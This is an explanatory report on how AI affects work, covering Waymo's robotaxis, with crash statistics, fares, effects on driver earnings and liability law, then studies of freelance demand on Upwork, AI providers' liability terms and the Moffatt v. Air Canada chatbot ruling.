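In 2024 Waymo researchers published EMMA, a driving model based on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn right at the next junction", and outputs the coordinates of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds. It writes these coordinates as text, the way a chatbot writes a reply. Its planning scores improved by 6.7% when the researchers had it describe the scene and its reasoning before giving the path.

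EMMA was a research project, not the software in Waymo's taxis. It could take in only a few video frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed too much computing to react quickly. In December 2025 Waymo described a system that keeps a model adapted from Gemini for rare scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a burning car in the road ahead, while a faster component processes the sensor readings. Waymo uses these large models to train smaller ones that fit in the car, and a separate layer of software checks each planned path.

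General knowledge helps a self-driving system handle things that seldom appear in driving data. For example, an AI model that has read about parades can recognise a person in a dinosaur costume. The rest of the system's ability comes from millions of miles of driving records, the car's sensors, and tests of one type of car in particular cities, none of which come with a chatbot such as Gemini on a phone.

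### Waymo and its rivals

Waymo served 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The company says little about its fleet, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. With the smaller cities, the total is at least 3,600.

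The most reliable count of rides comes from California, where companies must report to the regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization*, an investor research report, gives 500,000 paid rides a week nationwide in April 2026. If cars elsewhere gave as many rides each as those in California, the national total in September would have been around 600,000 a week, though cars in new cities probably give fewer.

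Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco area. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported that Tesla had about 156 cars and Waymo roughly 1,000 at the turn of the year. Tesla's cars in California still had an employee on board because the company lacked the permits to run without one. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco in a vehicle with no steering wheel.

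The main competition comes from Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide in China. Baidu said that Apollo Go passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the same scale as Waymo at the time. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts the cost of Baidu's current model at $28,000 to $30,000, while Waymo is still aiming to get below $50,000.

There were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador (2026), *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. London alone has about 15 times as many licensed taxi and private-hire drivers.

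### Crash rates

A passenger who gets home can't tell whether the driver was safe or just lucky. One person drives too few miles for statisticians to measure their risk of a serious crash. A robotaxi fleet uses the same software in every car, so statisticians can pool the miles from all its cars to estimate the fleet's risk.

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison, which its own researchers calculate. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

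| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

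The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require every robotaxi company to file. The human figures come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Because busy districts have more crashes, the comparison gives the most weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury rate, because a federal estimate suggests that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

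The crash counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person hit the Waymo, whoever was at fault. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Its advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can do much less to prevent a crash when the driver behind is looking at a phone.

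The method has passed peer review, most recently in a paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also posts the underlying data for others to check. None of the method's known weaknesses is large enough to explain the gap between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers, but they do affect what a passenger should conclude.

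The most important limitation of comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers is that the human figures cover everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and teenage drivers. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers alone. The comparison therefore shows that a city would have fewer crashes if Waymo's cars replaced average traffic, but not that they are safer than a sober chauffeur with 20 years' experience. Waymo's advantage also holds against newer human-driven cars, which are a somewhat harder test. In a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

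Deaths are too rare to compare separately. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so on average they would have had only about three in the distance Waymo has covered. The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and halted service for more than two months in mid-2026. None of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo's cars often travel with nobody inside to injure. In California, they had no rider for 47.9% of their miles between July and September 2026. This can explain only a little of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the airbag figures fell by the same 82%.

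Crash rates also don't count bad driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 Austin's school district counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault, but none of those incidents would show up in the table. The table also covers only Waymo. No rival, American or Chinese, has published a comparison on this scale, so a passenger in another company's robotaxi cannot assume it has the same record.

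### Fares and waiting times

Removing the driver has not yet made rides cheap. Obi (2026), an app that compares ride prices, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the area to its south in late 2025. On average, Waymo cost 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. These fares exclude tips, so a passenger who always tips Uber drivers 15% would pay slightly less with Waymo.

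Tesla charged an average of $1.99 a kilometre, less than half as much as the other three. But it was still paying a person to sit in each of those cars, so the low fare cannot have come from saving on drivers and was more likely a launch price. Tesla also had the longest waits, as one would expect from a fleet of only 156 cars.

People usually expect robotaxi fares to be lower because the driver's pay is the largest part of the cost. But an Uber driver also supplies the car and goes home when business is slow, while Waymo has to buy, charge, clean and repair its cars whether or not anybody wants a ride. Empty miles add to the cost, since remote staff help a car about as often per mile when it has no passenger. In June 2026 Waymo started selling a $30 monthly membership, which Miller (2026), in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, thought gave riders little in return. Zoox could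 also cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

The median Uber or Lyft ride in San Francisco costs $16.95, and at that fare a Waymo would cost about $2.15 more than an Uber. If Uber drivers have injury crashes at the average human rate, choosing Waymo for rides of 4.25 miles, its average in California, would avoid one injury crash in about 76,000 rides. Riders would pay roughly $160,000 extra for each crash avoided. Most of those injuries are minor, and some of the people hurt would be outside the car. Passengers who pay the premium may care at least as much about having the car to themselves as about safety.

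Larger robotaxi fleets could also worsen congestion for everyone on the road, according to University of Maryland research reported in Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). Robotaxis take up the same road space whether or not they are carrying passengers.

### What has happened to drivers' earnings

The best data come from Gridwise, whose app ride-hailing drivers use to track their income. They seem to point both ways.

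According to 2025 figures cited by The Rideshare Guy, drivers' hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix. Gridwise (2026) reported in January that hourly pay was falling in three of five robotaxi cities but rising nationwide. Drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year before, compared with 2.6% fewer nationally, according to Quartz. But the share of their time spent carrying passengers fell only slightly faster than elsewhere. This suggests that the trips left for human drivers had become longer, although heavier traffic would have the same effect.

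Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares spring 2024 with spring 2026, and its findings look better for drivers. In San Francisco, the median fare stayed the same, but the platform's cut fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentive payments fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Uber and Lyft may be giving up part of their margin to keep drivers from leaving.

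The platforms' fee rate fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 46% in San Francisco. Using Gridwise's data, Tidmarsh (2026) reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. In Atlanta, the fee rate fell by more than a quarter, but a drivers' union still says that Waymo is pushing pay down, according to Landymore (2026) in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. If lower fees have protected drivers in San Francisco, that protection will last only as long as Uber and Lyft need them.

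Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from that of other changes in these cities. Its averages also cover only drivers who are still working, so if the lowest earners had quit, the average would rise without anyone being better off. Nobody has yet published a study of robotaxis like Berger, Chen and Frey's study of Uber, though Waymo's city-by-city expansion would make one possible.

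Human drivers and driverless cars seem likely to share the roads for some time. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin suggests that drivers could lose income and passengers could get poorer service during that period, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This could happen if robotaxis take the short trips in the busy centre of town, because the drivers who served the outskirts between those trips would then have less reason to work.

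Driverless cars still need some human workers. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's fleet, as Landymore reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026). In early 2026, Waymo tried paying food couriers in Atlanta to shut doors that passengers had left open, because its cars cannot leave with a door open.

### What a chauffeur does besides driving

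Drivers do many things that they don't charge for separately. A chauffeur loads the luggage, waits outside a meeting that overruns, knows which hotel entrance to use and notices a phone left on the back seat. For a frail passenger, a driver may offer an arm from the front door to the car, help with the seat belt, fold the walking frame and go into the hospital to find a wheelchair. A robotaxi does none of this, and it may stop some way down the street if it can't find a legal space nearer.

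For an old person going home after an operation, having someone to help can matter more than the driving, so families often pay a taxi driver or a carer for the trip. Some passengers, though, would rather have no stranger in the car, and passengers who are blind or have epilepsy may value being able to travel without asking anybody.

In August 2026 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quoted the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas, who called the cars a step forward for people whose medical conditions limit their driving. In October Waymo quoted the founder of a seniors' charity in San Diego, who made a similar point. Waymo chose the quotations, and the epilepsy charity is its partner, but the benefit is plausible for anyone who can walk to the car. Whether this is a new use of AI depends on whether they would otherwise have called an Uber. So far few people of any kind have switched. According to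 the USC Schaeffer Center, only a small minority of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed in spring 2026 had used a driverless service in the past year.

### Who is the driver, and who pays

When a human taxi driver runs somebody over, it is clear who is legally to blame. For autonomous vehicles, California has had to decide who takes the driver's place. Its vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, this suggests that the company is the operator. A company must also show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages before putting such cars on the road.

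In 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead, which it must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. An injured person can sue the company, but generally has to prove that it was negligent or that the car was defective. Proving either may require expert evidence about software.

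California's power over robotaxi companies lies mainly in their permits, which a company can lose after one crash, while few translators or sound engineers could lose their trade over one mistake. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

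Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in a single scheme who is responsible for self-driving cars. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Every authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation. Someone in the driving seat commits no offence if the car speeds while driving itself. A taxi with no driver needs a licensed operator, whose duties include dealing with breakdowns.

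In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects crash victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A British victim would therefore avoid the dispute over software that a victim in California might face.

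Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, and the government aims to bring the rest into force in the second half of 2027. It opened an early permit route for driverless passenger services in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Uber and the British company Wayve launched that service in September with a person at the wheel, ready to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*). That person is still the driver if the car hits someone. Transport for London had licensed the cars as private-hire vehicles (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*), which must have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Passengers pay the normal Uber fare (Pandey, 2026, *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers*).

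## What clients still hire freelancers to do

Sound engineers, translators, interpreters and drivers work under different rules and for different customers, so studying one trade is not enough to tell which features of a job keep clients paying a person. Online marketplaces for freelance work allow a broader comparison. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients hire people for writing, video, legal work, software, translation, audio production and dozens of other services. Clients post jobs with a fixed budget or an hourly rate, and freelancers bid for them. Upwork does not cover driving because freelancers deliver their work online.

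### What people ask ChatGPT and what they pay for

In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026), Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork used an AI model to sort 36,896 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories of work. They then compared each category's share of the conversations with its share of Upwork job posts.

| Activity | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year (percentage points) |
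|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | +0.11 |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 |
| Mobile development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +2.27 |
| Software testing | 0.1% | 8.7% | +0.58 |

People pay freelancers for technical and visual work, and go to ChatGPT for text and advice. A client can read a draft blog post and decide in a minute whether it is good enough. A chatbot can write the script for a video, but finishing the video also takes footage, editing software and hours of cutting.

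Chin and colleagues then tested whether the activities that are popular on ChatGPT are the ones that clients have stopped posting. Their measure of AI intensity is a ratio:

AI intensity = share of ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025 ÷ share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023

In early 2023, content writing's share of ChatGPT use was about 3 times its share of Upwork posts. If its share of ChatGPT use was then close to its 14.5% average, writing made up nearly 5% of Upwork posts, compared with 1.3% three years later. For video and animation, the published shares imply a ratio of roughly 0.15.

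If people were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with a ratio above 1 would lose share on Upwork and those below 1 would gain it. Of the 63 categories, 43 followed that pattern. Among the other 20, six had a ratio above 1 but gained share, and 14 had a ratio below 1 but lost it. About half of the categories would have fit the pattern by chance, so ChatGPT use gives some indication of where demand went but doesn't reliably predict the change in any single category.

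Web development lost 1.98 percentage points of share in the year to mid-2026, more than any other category, although it accounts for less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. The sample covers only individual consumer accounts on ChatGPT, so it misses clients who build websites with AI coding tools. A trade that rarely appears in the sample may therefore still be affected by AI. Corporate and contract law gained 0.49 points and immigration law gained 0.41, even though anyone can ask a chatbot about a lease or a visa.

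Upwork's categories include translation, audio production, and one that combines language tutoring with interpreting. Chin and colleagues print figures only for the 15 categories with the largest gains and the 15 with the largest losses, and none of these three is among them. The smallest gain listed is 0.04 percentage points and the smallest loss is 0.09, so each of the three must have changed by an amount between a 0.09-point loss and a 0.04-point gain. Such a change could still be large relative to a category's size, since a category with 0.5% of posts could lose almost a fifth of its share without making the list.

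### Problems with the comparison

All of these figures are shares of a shrinking total. Upwork posts fell overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives counts from the data firm Vollna. In 2025, posts fell in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories, including writing by 32% and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, posts across the whole marketplace fell by 19.1%.

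If that last figure is a year-on-year change, a category can gain share in the table while its freelancers lose work. Video and animation rose from 8.6% to 10.0% of posts, but with 19.1% fewer posts overall, the number of video posts would have fallen by about 6%. Mobile development, whose share rose from 5.5% to 7.8%, would still have grown by about 14%. These are rough calculations because the two sets of numbers come from different counts.

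Chin and colleagues also could not match the people in the two datasets. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a wedding speech counts towards the writing share but would probably never have hired a writer. The researchers set out to sample about 100,000 conversations and kept 37% of them after removing schoolwork, conversations with no clear purpose and those that fitted no Upwork category. Many of those they kept were personal. The ratio therefore combines conversations that replaced a job post with new uses, and nobody can tell from it how many there were of each.

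The comparison also doesn't identify a cause, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. Clients may have changed what they wanted for reasons unrelated to AI. The method also works against finding substitution, because both the intensity ratio and the later change in share are divided by the early 2023 share. A category that happened to have few posts in early 2023 would show high intensity, followed by a gain in share as it recovered.

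OpenAI has an interest in showing that ChatGPT reorganises work without wiping it out, and Upwork needs clients and investors to believe that people will keep hiring freelancers. The two companies also do business together, and OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* describes Upwork as an "OpenAI shop". Upwork's admissions are therefore more credible than its reassurances. According to Huxiu, Upwork's managers acknowledged on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

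### Larger budgets at almost the same hourly rate

The most encouraging finding for freelancers is that fixed budgets were on average about 70% higher in AI-related posts than in other posts, and still 52% higher when Chin and colleagues compared posts in the same category and month. They counted a post as AI-related if the client wanted AI skills, required AI tools or needed somebody to improve what an AI had produced.

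On hourly jobs, the extra money for AI-related work mostly pays for more hours. After the same adjustment, clients offered only about 1.5% more per hour for this work, but the freelancers they hired worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, that is about 43% more money per contract, not far from the 52% gap in fixed budgets. AI-related posts list only slightly more tasks than others, 3.35 against 3.19, so most of the extra hours must go into doing each task more thoroughly or at greater length.

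Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper production encourages clients to try more alternatives and refine the result. But they did not adjust for client size, and companies with bigger budgets may be more likely to ask for AI. The budgets are also what clients offered, which may differ from what they paid.

Upwork has advertised a much larger premium, reporting in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) that freelancers in AI earned over 40% more per hour than those doing other work. That figure compares people in different trades, and a machine learning engineer would have charged more than a data-entry clerk even if ChatGPT didn't exist. The premium may also be shrinking. According to Upwork data cited by Huxiu, generative AI and creative contracts rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income from each fell 13%.

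### Studies that estimate a cause

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it. They usually compare the change in trades whose work ChatGPT can do with the change over the same months in trades whose work it cannot. If copywriters' contracts fell by 10% and photographers' by 4%, the estimated effect would be a fall of six percentage points. That estimate is right only if contracts in both trades would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT.

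*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) was among the first studies of how generative AI affects freelancers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month, which implies they earned about 3% less per job. Image makers had larger losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. These estimates cover the first months of much weaker tools than today's, and they now matter mainly as the starting point of a trend.

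Studies of job posts found bigger drops. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu estimated that posts for writing and coding jobs that AI can automate fell 21% compared with more manual work, and posts for image creation fell 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Posts can fall much further than contracts per freelancer, because some posts never lead to a hire and some freelancers leave, so fewer people share the remaining work. A group led by Ole Teutloff found the sharpest falls in short jobs.

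The longest study so far, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. Each freelancer's exposure score was the share of tasks in their occupation that somebody could do equally well in half the time with a language model alone. Translation scored highest at 0.80. Creative writing scored 0.67, accounting 0.20, photography 0.02, and audio and music production zero.

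After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the category most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to those in an unexposed category. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the effect is still growing after more than three years.

The true effect is probably larger. The data leave out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. These likely include some who lost the most work. The scores also cover only language models. Siddiq and Zhang give graphic design a score of zero, although Hui and colleagues found that image makers lost jobs to image generators. The audio production score does not account for automated mastering services. Some of the supposedly unaffected trades have therefore lost work to AI too, which makes the losses in exposed trades look smaller by comparison.

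None of these studies tracks individual clients to see whether those that stopped hiring copywriters started paying for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which studies substitution at the firm level, notes that research on freelance platforms generally does not observe the firms that post the jobs.

### Whether experience protects freelancers

Hui and colleagues found that even the best freelance writers were not protected from losing clients to AI. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their summary of the study for Brookings, reports that experienced freelancers suffered more than less experienced ones.

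Siddiq and Zhang predicted each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and past jobs, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. To measure how much each kind mattered, they fitted the model with every combination of the four and averaged how far adding that kind moved the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the first three kinds, which signal quality, together became about 7.8% less important after ChatGPT's release, while price became 1.1% more important.

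The theory behind this is that AI helps weaker workers most, so their output becomes more like that of stronger ones. Clients then treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose the cheaper one. In the last four quarters, work in the most exposed category moved towards cheaper freelancers by 7.9% relative to an unexposed category. Price would also have become more important if clients had begun to read a high price as a sign of quality, but work should then have moved towards expensive freelancers.

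Siddiq and Zhang also split freelancers into two halves by how strong their profiles were before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters.

This last result could be due to chance. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random among the 102 types of work and repeated the calculation 2,000 times. The shuffled scores produced a change at least as large 35% of the time for the whole period and 17% of the time for the last four quarters. The combination of a smaller lead for strong profiles and a shift to cheaper freelancers appeared in only 4.4% of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5% for the last four quarters. The result also may not hold for the few freelancers at the very top, because the "stronger half" is a broad group.

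Beginners have not gained from the levelling either. According to Vollna, entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15% of Upwork posts in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, and the number of entry-level posts then fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Siddiq and Zhang's sample contains only people who already had work in 2022, so it can't be used to judge the prospects of someone trying to win a first contract. Teutloff and colleagues found that in trades that build AI, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

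These findings fit together if experience has two uses. It once reassured clients that a $200 article would be good, but they need less reassurance now that a chatbot can write a passable one. It also lets a freelancer take on a project that the client cannot divide into small instructions, and clients still pay for that. Some freelancers have adapted. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) found that Upwork freelancers bid on fewer jobs after ChatGPT appeared. The 2026 version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, adds that those in fields exposed to AI left their old specialities and bid for higher-value contracts, though specialised knowledge of one field made the move harder.

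More people may be competing for those contracts. Upwork's (2026) survey of 2,400 people found that 38% of skilled US knowledge workers freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, reports that when freelancers and clients have the same tools, prices come to be based on the faster working time.

### Whether checking AI output erodes skill

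Some of the remaining work is correcting what an AI produced. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this work harms the freelancers who do it. Freelancers have no employer to train them, so they learn mainly by doing paid jobs. A copywriter hired to correct a machine draft spends the time removing errors instead of writing, and gets worse at writing for lack of practice. Clients also pay less for correction because they believe almost anybody can do it.

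Rajpal calls the result a trap, because better models will need less correction. An agent that can finish a whole task will eventually take over the checking too, and by then the freelancer will have lost the old skill without learning a new one. Translators have already taken on harder checking for lower pay in post-editing, the correction of machine translations. Rajpal expects the same to happen to programmers, since finding a bug in plausible-looking code can require more seniority than writing the code. Translators have professional associations that publish guidance on rates, but most freelancers on Upwork have nothing similar.

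Rajpal's argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Rajpal relies on research about pay and on freelancers' accounts from an unfinished interview study, and has not measured anyone's skill before and after a period of checking. Editing other people's drafts can also teach a writer, as newspapers and publishers have long assumed, and Rajpal leaves open whether clients could design correction work so that freelancers still learn from it. The budget figures do not settle the matter, because Chin and colleagues group the repair of AI output with building chatbots and producing video.

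Freelancers are also using AI to learn. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many used assistants to plan their study and try out unfamiliar skills in private, but did not trust them as their main teachers because the advice was generic and took time to verify. Their learning had narrowed to skills that would help them win the next contract, which the researchers call "learning as survival". They also had no good way to prove to clients what they had learned from a chatbot.

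That last complaint makes Siddiq and Zhang's result more worrying for freelancers. Clients now give less weight to the education, experience and ratings that freelancers can show them, and they cannot see the new skills. Freelancers have less reason than in 2021 to spend six months improving at their craft, even if checking AI drafts does not harm anyone's ability.

### Which jobs clients keep paying for

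Job size is the best-supported predictor of whether clients still hire freelancers. Upwork reports that contracts under $500 have declined most, Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest falls in short jobs, and AI-related projects involve more hours than others. Clients can usually describe a small job in a paragraph and judge the result at a glance, which also makes it easy to give to a chatbot.

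How much the freelancer has to find out probably matters as well. The 2025 review *AI and Jobs* classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four measures: required knowledge, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and need for context. Product descriptions for an online shop score low on most of them. A product launch that needs a matching video, landing page and month of advertisements scores high, because somebody has to talk to the client, notice what does not fit and change it. Chin and colleagues found that clients who mention AI are more likely to combine tasks like this. Pairs of tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in others.

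Clients may also want somebody to take responsibility for the result. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists human accountability, along with personal contact, physical presence and judgement, among the reasons people may keep jobs whose tasks AI can perform. The rising share of legal posts on Upwork is weak evidence for this, because an increase in disputes or visa applications would also raise it.

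A job's difficulty and a freelancer's reputation are weaker predictors of whether clients still hire. Translation takes years to learn and has the highest exposure score of any trade on Upwork, and five-star reviews now bring in less work than they used to. Video editors and app developers have benefited from delivering a finished product, but web developers also deliver one, and their share of posts has fallen the most. For a sound engineer, mastering a single is the most exposed kind of job because it is small and has one step. Recording a band, repairing the takes and mixing an album over several weeks, with disagreements about how it should sound, is much safer, though far fewer clients can afford it.

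## Who answers when the advice is wrong

Some clients who still hire freelancers may be paying partly for someone to take responsibility for the result. How much that is worth depends on what a client can do after a mistake and whether AI companies offer anything comparable.

### What a client can do about a professional's mistake

Suppose a shopkeeper in England pays a solicitor to check a lease. The solicitor misses a clause that makes the tenant pay for a new roof, and two years later the shopkeeper gets a £40,000 bill.

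The shopkeeper's contract with the solicitor includes a promise of reasonable care and skill, even if it is unwritten. The solicitor also owes a duty of care under the law of negligence, which can protect people who relied on the advice without paying for it. On either basis, the shopkeeper has to show that a reasonably competent solicitor would have spotted the clause and that a warning would have changed what the shopkeeper did. A wrong answer alone is not enough, so the client usually bears the loss if judges disagree about what a clause means and the solicitor's reading is rejected.

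A client can also complain to the regulator, which costs much less than suing. Solicitors need a licence, and the profession's regulators and disciplinary tribunal can fine them or stop them practising. An ombudsman can order a firm to pay compensation without a lawsuit.

Liability insurance matters because a solicitor may not have £40,000 to pay a claim. Solicitors' firms in England must carry cover of at least £2 million for any one claim. American clients have less protection, since only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. Florida lets doctors practise without malpractice insurance if they tell their patients.

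### What AI companies promise their users

If the shopkeeper had pasted the lease into a chatbot, the main document to consult would be the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both put use of the product solely at the user's own risk.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
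| For a free user | $100 | $100 |
| For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 |
| Checking | User must evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate | User should not rely on the output without confirming it independently |
| Professional advice | Output is no substitute for it | User may not rely on the service for advice on securities or other financial products |
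| Who must cover the company's losses if others sue over the user's activity | Businesses only | Every user |

Anthropic explains its rule on financial advice by noting that it is not a registered investment adviser.

In the earlier invented example, a chatbot translated a contract with $10,000 at stake, and the client's expected cost was $502. Recovering $100 after a serious error would lower that to $497. Even this assumes that the client wins, because the caps limit what the companies might owe and do not guarantee a payment.

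The rules on checking are harder to follow than they look, because the shopkeeper would have to go back to the solicitor to comply with them, though they might ask better questions and pay less.

OpenAI's usage policies also bar people from using its products to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT will still draft a contract for anyone who asks, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* points out, so in practice the rule shifts blame for the advice more than it prevents it.

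Loyal Agents (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that users bear the risk of relying on the output, and that the companies do not expressly accept any duty of loyalty. A solicitor owes clients that duty, and may not act for a landlord while advising the tenant.

OpenAI takes the same approach with professional customers. Its *Service Terms* require clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to check the information and use their own judgement about each patient. A patient can still sue a doctor who follows a bad suggestion.

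These terms apply only as far as the law allows. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a contract to escape liability for a death or injury that its negligence caused. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

The best-known ruling on bad advice from a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the day his grandmother died in November 2022 and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

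Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund within a week and spent months corresponding with Air Canada. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay.

In a case before British Columbia's online tribunal for small disputes, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

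Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but that defence failed because it never produced them as evidence.

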